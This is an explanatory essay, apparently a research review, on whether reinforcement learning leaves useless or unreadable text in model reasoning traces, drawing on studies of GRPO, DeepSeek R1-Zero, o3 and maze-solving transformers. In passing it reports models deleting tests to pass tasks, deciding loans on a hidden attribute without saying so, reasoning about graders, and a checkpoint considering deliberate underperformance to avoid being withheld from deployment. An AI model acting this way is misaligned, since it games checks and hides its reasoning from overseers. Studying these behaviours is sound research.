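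Mao and colleagues also replaced the maths problems in the training prompts with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run still raised a later checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards apparently amplify behaviour that the model already has and the prompt elicits.

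For the gibberish hypothesis, it doesn't matter much whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change a model's habits a lot even when the reward carries no information. However, the habit that Shao and colleagues measured was common from the start, readable, and associated with better answers in that model. None of the experiments made a rare piece of nonsense common.

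### Length, sampling errors and small benefits

Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), divide each rollout's contribution by its length, but the version Chen and colleagues use does not. In *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), Zeng, Huang and colleagues describe GRPO's method of combining token contributions as an important design choice that has had too little attention.

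Dividing by length matters for filler because filler makes a rollout longer. Suppose a wrong rollout has 1,000 tokens and filler would double it to 2,000. Each token would then get 1/2,000 of the penalty instead of 1/1,000. The decision to write filler therefore gets half the penalty that leaving it out would, and the net push favours filler. In correct rollouts, filler dilutes the credit, so the net push is against it.

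This effect evens out if the model is equally likely to pad successful and failing rollouts. But if it rambles mostly when it is stuck and likely to fail, training will tend to encourage the rambling. This seems to me the most plausible way for the algorithm itself to favour junk, because it works even if the junk is rare and has no effect on the answer. If this is right, the gibberish should be concentrated in failing rollouts.

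Sampling errors are another possible source of bias. Developers often generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences can make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the sampling program writes a token with probability *q* and the training program gives it probability *p*, the expected push is *c* × (*q* − *p*) instead of zero. The push can go in either direction, depending on whether the rollout was going well and which program gives the token the higher probability. A consistent error could add up over a long run, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour gibberish.

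The simplest explanation is that the token helps slightly. Suppose writing the filler raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. In groups of eight, this adds an average push of about 0.07, compared with a typical random push of 1.4. But the total benefit grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the total effect of luck grows only with its square root, so the benefit outweighs the luck after roughly 400 groups. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on more than 330,000 groups. A token whose benefit is too small for most experiments to detect could therefore spread if the choice to write it comes up often enough.

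Such a benefit might come from extra computation, as with the rows of dots in earlier experiments, or from something mundane, such as delaying a hasty answer. Either would change the hypothesis, because the gibberish would have a minor use from the start, and reinforcement and use would no longer be separate stages.

### Whether gibberish gains as the model improves

The same algebra counts against a related claim, that strange words should spread faster as a model gets better because more of its rollouts earn a reward. In a group of eight rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of +1 when four are correct, and about +0.38 when seven are. When all eight are correct, the advantage is zero, so training reinforces nothing in those rollouts, however strange.

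The claim would still fail if the raw reward were used without a baseline. If all eight rollouts are correct and each counts as +1, the four with filler each raise the filler's logit by 0.5 and the four without filler each lower it by 0.5, so the net change is zero.

Once a model solves a problem every time, the reward puts no pressure on it to tidy up its trace, so any gibberish that has already become a habit can stay.

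### Reasoning that used to matter

Caleb Biddulph builds on that idea in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025). He had expected reinforcement learning to make traces efficient, with every token helping the model, but he came to believe that traces often contain many tokens that don't help at all. He compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which also optimises without foresight and leaves vestigial organs behind.

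In his account, a model that at first reasons in its trace can gradually learn to find the answer internally, in a single pass through the network. The two routes compete during training. Once the internal route works just as well, writing out the reasoning no longer earns extra reward. Nothing removes the reasoning either, so the trace keeps roughly the form it had when learning stopped.

One of his examples comes from work by Baker and colleagues on models that cheat at programming tasks. When training penalised a model for mentioning its plan to delete the tests, the model wrote a long and apparently sincere attempt at the problem, followed by a vague phrase, and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph first assumed that the long attempt must contain a hidden message. He now speculates that the attempt was once a real way to solve the problem, that deleting the tests sometimes followed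 when it failed, and that training reinforced the whole sequence. He suggests checking how the traces changed during training.

In Biddulph's summary, training reinforces reasoning that *correlates* with reward, whether or not it caused the right answer. This is true of a single update, as the eight-rollout example shows, but it is too strong as a claim about the average. If text correlates with success only because of what came before it, the expected push on that text is zero.

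### The loan experiment

Biddulph's main evidence is a loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025), which the paper describes as preliminary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, was given short descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan, with their age, sex, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. The correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, but the model was not told this rule. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would be right about half the time.

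They trained the model using GRPO with eight rollouts per applicant. The reward depended on the recommendation, with smaller amounts for using the right format. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps, and its recommendations matched it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its traces, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where the model restated the application.

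At Biddulph's request, Arditi then forced the trained model to answer immediately:

| Condition | Agreement with the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then recommendation | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate recommendation, instructions that no longer asked for reasoning | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, because the model can usually do the work without it. He attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written a trace during training.

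That reading seems generous to me. Guessing would score about 50%, so without its trace the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may explain the loss, and the eight-point difference between the two sets of instructions shows that format matters. But the data fit equally well with a model that still relied partly on its trace.

Arditi and colleagues had found that the model did use its trace when making a recommendation. They took 1,200 responses in which the trace did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the original trace, and had the model make its recommendation again. If the model had been ignoring its trace, the recommendations should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same.

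The tone of the traces reflected the model's decision. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both applicants spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian but described a relatively high risk of default for the American. Anyone can read these traces, but no single trace shows that nationality affected the assessment.

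A commenter replied that this dependence may be shallow. In this account, the model chooses an answer when it reads the nationality, writes an excuse for that answer, and then copies the answer from the excuse because that is the easiest place to find it. Nothing in training would discourage this, since the trace never conflicted with the nationality. The commenter expected that a model trained on traces that conflicted with the nationality would learn to ignore them. One of the experimenters agreed with most of this and accepted the description of the trace as a reliable cache.

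So the tokens that training reinforced in the loan experiment probably did matter at first. Early in training, a favourable remark about a Canadian applicant would have made approval more likely, and approval earned the reward. The remark still had some of that effect at the end of training. The word "vestigial" suits this history fairly well, because vestigial organs were once useful.

Arditi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other hidden rules and measured how often the untrained model was right when its reasoning used the relevant attribute. Training tended to increase use of the attribute where that went with correct answers, and to reduce it where it went with wrong ones. Biddulph cites this as support for his view about correlation, but it doesn't separate the two possibilities either, since reasoning from a high net income presumably makes a model more likely to approve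 the loan. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to delete or replace the same kind of text at several points during training and see whether it ever affected the answer.

The loan traces are also in fluent English. They may show something about useless reasoning, but they are weak evidence about gibberish, because gibberish has to become common before it can become vestigial.

### Whether a length penalty would remove it

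The first commenter on Biddulph's post thought that most vestigial reasoning would disappear if a model were trained heavily on outcomes alone, with strong pressure to keep the trace short, and tested on the kind of problem it was trained on. The commenter believed that models such as R1 ramble because their developers didn't penalise length.

The algebra supports the commenter. Under a length penalty, the expected change in the probability of useless filler is negative instead of zero, so training should remove the filler over enough rollouts.

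Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work, as he had already suggested in a footnote. But he advised against it because it would also encourage the kind of compression that the 2024 commenter had worried about. He thought that paraphrasing each sentence of the trace during training might prevent this, but that someone would have to test it. He also pointed out that in the loan task, the penalty would probably eliminate the trace entirely, while a vestigial trace at least gives some information, though unreliable, about how the model used to decide.

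The exchange is about penalties that developers add deliberately, but ordinary training can also favor shorter reasoning traces. The model in the test-deletion example left out words like "the" and "is", which is hard to explain if shorter traces had no advantage. Biddulph guesses that some traces earned no reward because they grew too long for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. That may have taught the model to drop small words but not whole lines of useless reasoning.

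### How many steps affect the answer

Some kind of useless text does seem common in the output of finished models. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to see whether the step could support the answer by itself. The step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects.

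A revised version of the paper counts the steps that score 0.005 or less, meaning that the change moved the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH benchmark, these were nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer of them. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some passages in which a model appears to check its own work also had almost no effect.

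Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened in this way. Its average trace on MATH went from 732 tokens to 488 with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The text of the paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

A low score does not prove that a step was useless in every sense. Checking a sum that was already right will not change the answer, but the same check might catch an error on another attempt. MATH problems are also fairly easy for current models, which may not need much of a trace to solve them. And because the method works by altering numbers, it is better suited to calculations than to gibberish without numbers. Still, the study establishes that models trained partly by reinforcement learning write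 a lot of text that isn't needed to solve the problem at hand.

### Measuring importance before and after training

Researchers can't tell from a finished model whether training produced the useless text or merely failed to remove it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two quantities in traces from before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning.

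**Causal Importance of Reasoning** (CIR) is a measure of how much the answer depends on the trace. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token in turn and force the model to answer. If *p*ₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, and *p*_T is the probability after the whole trace, then:

CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A CIR near zero means the model gave its answer about the same probability before it wrote anything as it did afterward.

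**Sufficiency of Reasoning** (SR) measures whether someone else could get an answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. Each trace scores 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't, and the scores are averaged over many traces. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

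A private working language should produce a high CIR and a low SR, because the model would depend on text that an outside reader couldn't use. Useless gibberish should score low on both. A merely vague trace can also have a low SR, so a high CIR with a low SR is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the model is using a code.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check, such as small sudokus and matrix manipulations. Accuracy improved overall, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks that started with a high CIR or SR tended to finish with a high one, with correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

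As a check, they trained separate copies of the model to answer directly, without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies trained to reason were about 5 points less accurate on average than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure had ended higher, they were about 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore seem to reflect traces that the model did not need.

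These results fit the zero-expectation argument well. The model already wrote explanations before this training because its developers had taught it to follow instructions. On tasks it could learn without explanations, the reward would not be expected to strengthen or remove them. Yu and colleagues describe matrix-manipulation traces that decayed into general plans or partial restatements of the task while accuracy improved. This is good evidence that useless text can persist, and that it can become less informative once nothing depends on it. It is not evidence that training makes useless text more common, and the examples are vague English, not gibberish. The main results also come from a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks that often don't require a trace, so they may not generalize to large models on hard problems.

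Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with almost no CIR or SR and trained only on the reasoning, leaving out the answers, so that the model would learn how to approach a task without being given its solution:

| Example traces | Final CIR | Final SR | Final accuracy |
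|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 | about 0.3 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | roughly 0.5 to 0.63 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | roughly 0.5 to 0.63 |

Even two or eight examples raised CIR to between 0.18 and 0.28 and SR to between 0.45 and 0.5. DeepSeek's readable examples may have helped R1 in the same way, by giving it a kind of reasoning worth relying on.

The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with any paraphrase of the question removed. The improvement remained. The extra rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model got almost no answers right at the start.

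CIR rewards a model for depending on its trace, whether or not anyone else can read it, so a model that used gibberish as a private working language would still earn the full bonus. SR rewards a trace only if another model can get the answer from it. In these experiments the model wrote ordinary English and the two measures rose together, but a developer worried about private languages would have more reason to reward SR.

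## 2025: strange words in the traces of DeepSeek and OpenAI models

The useless text in the experiments above was readable, but in 2025 DeepSeek and OpenAI described traces from much larger models that were hard to read. DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English. OpenAI's o3 gave some ordinary words new meanings, and sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" for no apparent reason. This repetition became the best-known gibberish from any reasoning model, but it seems to have become common only after OpenAI's safety training, so it may not come from outcome rewards.

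### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* tentatively attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to the base model, which learned mostly from text in those two languages. The reinforcement learning questions were also all in Chinese or English.

DeepSeek doesn't say how often R1-Zero mixed languages or exactly what else made its traces hard to read. When DeepSeek later selected traces to train R1, it threw out those with mixed languages, repetition, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which suggests what the problems were. A patient reader who knew both languages could presumably follow a trace with most of these faults. So R1-Zero is good evidence that outcome-based training can leave a model's reasoning messy, but weak evidence that it produces gibberish.

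R1-Zero also shows that a rare word can become common within a single training run. DeepSeek counted words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout at step 8,200, which may have left more room for second thoughts. "Wait" probably spread because it was useful, since it often introduces a correction.

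### A reward for staying in one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If the target language is English and 900 words of a 1,000-word trace are English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek adds this to the reward for the answer, which is 1 or 0 on a maths problem. In this example, getting the answer right raises the total by 1, while making the whole trace English raises it by only 0.1.

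The language reward can have a large effect on problems the model has already mastered, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, the answer reward alone gives each of them an advantage of zero. Suppose eight of the traces are entirely in English and score 1 for language, while the other eight score 0.9. The average language reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be just as large if half the answers were wrong and the traces were equally consistent in language.

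However, the reward does not depend on what the words mean. "Disclaim disclaim illusions" would get a perfect score, and so would a private code made of English words.

DeepSeek tested its language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the same readable examples as R1. The model's language consistency gradually got worse during reinforcement learning without the reward, but stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same either way, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

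This is DeepSeek's most informative result for the gibberish hypothesis because it compares training with and without the reward and follows the change over time. Reinforcement learning apparently made language mixing more common, even in a model that had started from readable examples.

It is less clear why the model switched languages. On average, training doesn't push a useless token's probability up or down, so switching may have helped the model slightly. The lower coding scores fit this explanation, but a second reward can also lower scores by competing with the first. Chance may have played a part too. If the small model used the same settings as R1, clipping is a less likely cause here than in the experiments with random rewards. DeepSeek set R1's clip ratio to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, whereas 0.2 is typical. At a ratio of 10, clipping doesn't stop a token's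 probability from rising until it has increased elevenfold, and never stops the probability from falling.

### What the readable examples did

DeepSeek made the readable examples for R1 from R1-Zero's traces. It sampled multiple attempts at each of several thousand problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. For traces that mixed languages, DeepSeek told the language model to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

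DeepSeek says that it shaped R1's traces mainly to give users a better experience, and warns that their lively, first-person style mostly reflects this engineering. R1's readability is therefore not evidence that outcome rewards favour readable reasoning.

The model's scores, in per cent, changed considerably from stage to stage:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
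| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 more examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of readable examples. The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME but worse on the other two tests. DeepSeek changed many other things between the two models, and R1 became much better at coding, so the lower scores can't simply be attributed to making the reasoning readable.

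The readable examples did not solve the problem permanently. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek still found the model's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", and filtered it before using it to train the model further. Language mixing also appeared often in the second stage, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. (Other researchers later scored the legibility of both R1 and R1-Zero.)

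### Two kinds of strangeness in o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. As with o1, ordinary users could see only summaries of the traces.

That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper studies whether training can stop models from covertly pursuing goals of their own. It also prints extracts from o3's unsummarised traces, so the suspicion that a summarising model had garbled the o1 examples doesn't apply to them.

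In its traces, o3 sometimes uses an ordinary word with a special but fairly consistent meaning. For example, it uses "watchers" to mean people or systems that might be checking its behaviour. A reader can work out this meaning from a few examples and then follow the sentence.

At other times, o3 repeats a small set of words that don't fit the context, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade", and their dictionary meanings don't help a reader understand the text. One trace in the paper contains the remark "Ok I'm going insane". The model often gets out of these loops and continues with the problem.

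Some words belong to both groups. In one trace, "But bigger vantage:" introduces a new consideration, so "vantage" seems to mean something like "point". When the same word appears in a loop, it has no discernible meaning.

### Counting the words

The paper's appendix compares each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in ordinary web text from around 2017 to find extreme outliers. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in o3's traces as on the web. Such ratios can look more dramatic than they are because they depend on how rare the word is on the web. If a word accounts for one in ten million words on the web, a ratio of 60,000 means six in every thousand words of the traces, which would still be very noticeable.

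The strange words were more common when o3 answered GPQA science questions than when it took the alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to deceive or break rules. A model has little to hide when answering a chemistry question, which suggests that the vocabulary is more likely a habit that appears during long, difficult reasoning than mainly a way to hide misbehaviour. The comparison doesn't show what causes it.

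Word counts easily find loops, since a word that a model repeats fifty times stands out. They often miss new meanings, because a word like "scoreboard" can change its meaning without becoming especially common, and someone has to read the traces to notice. This is a problem for anyone monitoring a model, because words with new meanings are more likely to carry information than words repeated in a loop.

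### New meanings before safety training

The September paper mostly described a finished model, so it could not show which stage of training produced the strange words. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published an analysis of o3 checkpoints from before any safety training. They studied "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model when the scenario includes no information about this. Metagaming increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at improving o3's capabilities.

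The vocabulary changed as well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five alignment tests. Early checkpoints rarely used them, but later checkpoints used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever or whatever was grading the model. The researchers say they needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

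The name "Redwood" shows how a new meaning can mislead a reader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the evaluator, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five alignment tests, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The name appeared most often in one test, at about once in every 2,900 tokens of reasoning.

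These results are good evidence of semantic drift during reinforcement learning, and they rule out safety training as its only source. They are weaker evidence for the gibberish hypothesis, in which a meaningless token later acquires a use. "Watchers" is an ordinary English word whose meaning stretched in a fairly natural direction, and a model that writes more about being graded needs some word for the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also did not report how removing or replacing these words affects the model's answers, so the words' causal role is uncertain.

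The choice of tests also limits the result. All five involve oversight, deception or conflicts of interest, so mentions of graders are to be expected. Schoen and Nitishinskaya initially picked the tests for technical reasons and acknowledge that they had no principled reason to combine these five. The counts don't show whether mathematical or scientific words changed meaning in a similar way.

### A trace that is hard to follow as a whole

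In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the LessWrong version of the analysis, one of the researchers quotes a trace from before safety training. The model has been told that a high score on a test will prevent its deployment. It considers whether the testers could tell a cunning model that fails deliberately from an incompetent one, then writes: "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". It concludes that the real test must be of cunning, and that a typical model would fail it by scoring too high.

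A reader could cut the three strange words from that sentence without any obvious loss to the argument, though removing them might still change what the model writes next. The sentence is a useful example because the loop vocabulary appears in it before safety training, next to reasoning that makes sense.

Even so, translating every strange word would help only up to a point, because most of the difficulty in these traces doesn't come from individual words. The researcher describes the reasoning as so long, roundabout and dependent on the model's own vocabulary that it is "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted as it did.

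A trace can be hard to follow even when the model is reasoning well. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a companion post about the same checkpoints, describes a test in which a hint about the reward conflicts with the instructions. The researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and the late checkpoint still decoded it entirely within its trace. The trace as a whole therefore supported a long and exact calculation, whether or not the strange words contributed to it.

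### Loops after safety training

The loops have a different history from the new meanings. In a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one of the researchers says that repetition like "disclaim disclaim illusions" was less frequent before alignment training than in the finished o3. The researcher originally thought the loops came entirely from capabilities training but, after seeing the earlier checkpoints, tentatively attributed the extra illegibility to alignment training.

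The safety training was deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes as teaching a model the text of safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. This includes supervised fine-tuning on traces, which acts on the reasoning directly. The result is surprising because DeepSeek used fine-tuning on examples to make R1's traces *more* readable.

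If loops appear in 1% of the example traces, supervised fine-tuning will tend to move the model towards producing loops about 1% of the time. One guess is that the examples contained more loops than the model's usual traces, so fine-tuning on them increased the loops. Another guess is that fine-tuning disturbed the model less directly, for instance by making it write about safety rules in a style it had not used before.

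The evidence for the finding is also limited. It comes from comparing earlier checkpoints with the finished model, not from an experiment in which only one of two copies of o3 received the safety training. The comment doesn't include counts of the loops at each stage. The loop words were already present before safety training, so that training can't have introduced them, though it may have taken them from occasional to frequent.

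If the researcher is right, people have often drawn the wrong lesson from o3, because its loops seem to have become common through a stage in which OpenAI did train on the traces. The loops do resemble the nonsense that the four-step argument of 2024 predicted would accumulate because nobody rewarded the model for making sense. But o3's best evidence about outcome rewards is the change in the meanings of words, which is less striking and doesn't involve gibberish.

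Safety training also changed the content of the traces in other ways. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task it barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in a test of deliberate underperformance it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. They say that where the reasoning disappeared, the model may have learned better motives or stopped writing its reasoning down. Because these changes are so large and uneven, a finished model's traces are a poor guide to how reinforcement learning for capabilities affected them.

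### OpenAI's later models

Some of the words o3 used often also appear in the traces of its successor, GPT-5. Extracts that METR published in 2025 contain "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow". They also contain a new oddity, stray quotation marks where a word should be.

GPT-5 is probably not a second, independent case, because it and o3 are unlikely to have arrived at "marinade" separately. OpenAI may have built GPT-5 partly on o3 or on traces that o3 wrote, and GPT-5 could then have picked up the vocabulary by imitation. If so, its strange words would show that such habits are hard to get rid of, but not that reinforcement learning regularly produces them.

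People who have read traces from GPT-5.1, a later model than o3, describe them as less strange than o3's and closer to ordinary human writing. OpenAI may have trained the traces to be readable, or it may have fixed something in the earlier training. Researchers disagree about which is more likely and about what o3 implies for other companies' models.

A different kind of oddity then increased. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its system card, a document about the model's training and safety tests, includes measurements by Apollo Research of how much of the reasoning is in a non-Latin script:

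| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

That is an increase from about one token in 6,000 for GPT-5 to one in 180 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo reports that the foreign words often make sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English reasoning. As with R1-Zero, someone who knows the languages can therefore read much of the text, and a program could probably translate most of the rest. But GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning still sometimes broke down into repetitive loops. Apollo found that foreign words were more common there, so not all of them were substitutes in otherwise clear reasoning.

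## October 2025: how a useless token could acquire a use

The extracts from o3 contain many strange words, but they can't show what the words did for the model, if anything. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a LessWrong post by 1a3orn (2025), sets out six possible explanations and some observations that might distinguish them. The post also suggests how a useless token could become part of the model's reasoning. It doesn't explain the last step, in which the token gets a meaning, but a small model from signalling theory shows how that could happen and why it often wouldn't.

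### Six explanations

One possibility is that the model develops a language that suits its purposes better than English. It might stretch the meaning of one ordinary word, as o3 did with "watchers", then of many more, until outsiders can't follow. The model would be reasoning in these strange words, so deleting them should lower its accuracy a great deal. 1a3orn also expects their frequencies to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as words in human languages do, with a few very common words and many rarer ones whose frequency falls in a regular way.

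The words could instead be spandrels, the evolutionary term for by-products that serve no purpose themselves. 1a3orn compares them to red socks that an athlete wore in a few winning games and now wears to every important one. Earlier sections examined this kind of accidental reinforcement, which needs luck or some small benefit to start. Deleting spandrels should have little or no effect on performance, and the network's later computation should barely depend on them.

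In the context refresh explanation, the tokens are useful but don't do any reasoning. A model's recent text strongly influences what it writes next, so a model that keeps trying the same failed approach may have trouble stopping. A hundred tokens of nonsense push the old approach further back in the text and make a new one more likely. In the o3 trace with the remark about going insane, the next line is "Let's step back", and the model then returns to the question. If this explanation is right, the nonsense should come in large blocks, and deleting it should lower accuracy somewhat, or at least lower the chance that one of several attempts succeeds. Models that can use tools should produce less of it, since a tool call also interrupts the repetition.

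If a model used these words to deliberately conceal something, they should be more common when a person is likely to be checking. 1a3orn doubts the concealment explanation, provided that developers don't train on what the traces say. Word counts from o3 were already evidence against it. "Marinade", for example, was 8,344 times as common as in ordinary text when o3 answered science questions, and 6,943 times as common during alignment tests.

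A model's language could drift at random without any benefit, just as the language of people isolated on an island for four centuries would change without necessarily improving. The model would reason in the new words, but they would work no better than the old ones, so a penalty for leaving English should not reduce performance. 1a3orn believes that such penalties do reduce it slightly, and that drift is therefore not the full explanation. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the lower coding scores under DeepSeek's language reward may have had another cause.

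The last explanation is conflicting habits, which 1a3orn calls conflicting shards. Two habits that each work well alone can interfere when a question triggers both, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. The resulting words would be useless or harmful. They should appear mostly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two difficult subjects, and should not become much more common during training.

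A commenter, Adele Lopez, described a use between language and context refresh. She sometimes chants "math math math" in her internal monologue, which seems to put her in the right frame of mind. A model might likewise write certain words to get itself thinking in a certain way. The choice of word would matter more for this than for refreshing the context, which almost any filler could do.

Deleting the tokens is a weaker test than it seems, because accuracy should fall somewhat whether they are a language, a context refresh or a cue for a frame of mind. Another commenter, Jozdien, pointed out that it might fall even if they are spandrels, since a model that normally writes these tokens is in an unfamiliar situation without them. Replacing them with other nonsense is more informative because it can distinguish a language from filler, though not from a cue.

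### Becoming useful without meaning anything

1a3orn thinks the explanations could conceivably follow one another. Strange tokens might start as spandrels. Training might then reinforce them because they happen to refresh the context, and the model might later start to reason with them, again by accident. 1a3orn doesn't claim that this usually happens and expects the mix of causes to change during training.

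The move from spandrel to context refresh is fairly easy to believe. Reward favours a token with even a slight benefit, and the token doesn't have to mean anything to have one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that a trace can help a great deal even when it has nothing to do with the problem. (The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026.)

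Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from mazes and solutions alone. Others also learned to write a trace before the solution, which recorded each step of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Because the models had never seen English, their traces could only have the meaning that the training data gave them. For a third set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces between problems, so that each maze came with the correct solution but a trace from a different maze.

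Each model in the table learned from 500,000 mazes of one kind, which contain no loops. The figures are the percentages of test mazes it solved:

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

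Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also generate mazes without loops. In a second experiment, the models learned from mazes with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. On new mazes of that kind, the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the model trained on irrelevant ones solved 89.1%.

Reinforcement learning widened the gap in the first experiment. After 140 steps of GRPO, the model with irrelevant traces solved 99.5% of familiar mazes, compared with 89.6% for the model with correct traces. None of the first model's traces was a valid search of the maze it was solving. In the second experiment, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. So outcome rewards can improve answers while the traces get worse by their original standard.

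Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and irrelevant traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell when a few of the traces were irrelevant and recovered when nearly all of them were. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The irrelevant traces may have helped by giving the model room for extra computation, as rows of dots can, but these accuracy figures don't establish that.

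This is good evidence that a model can learn to benefit from a trace that gives a reader no information about the problem. It is much weaker evidence that a model would invent such a trace, because the researchers supplied the traces and the model learned to imitate them. The traces were also orderly records of a real search, not gibberish.

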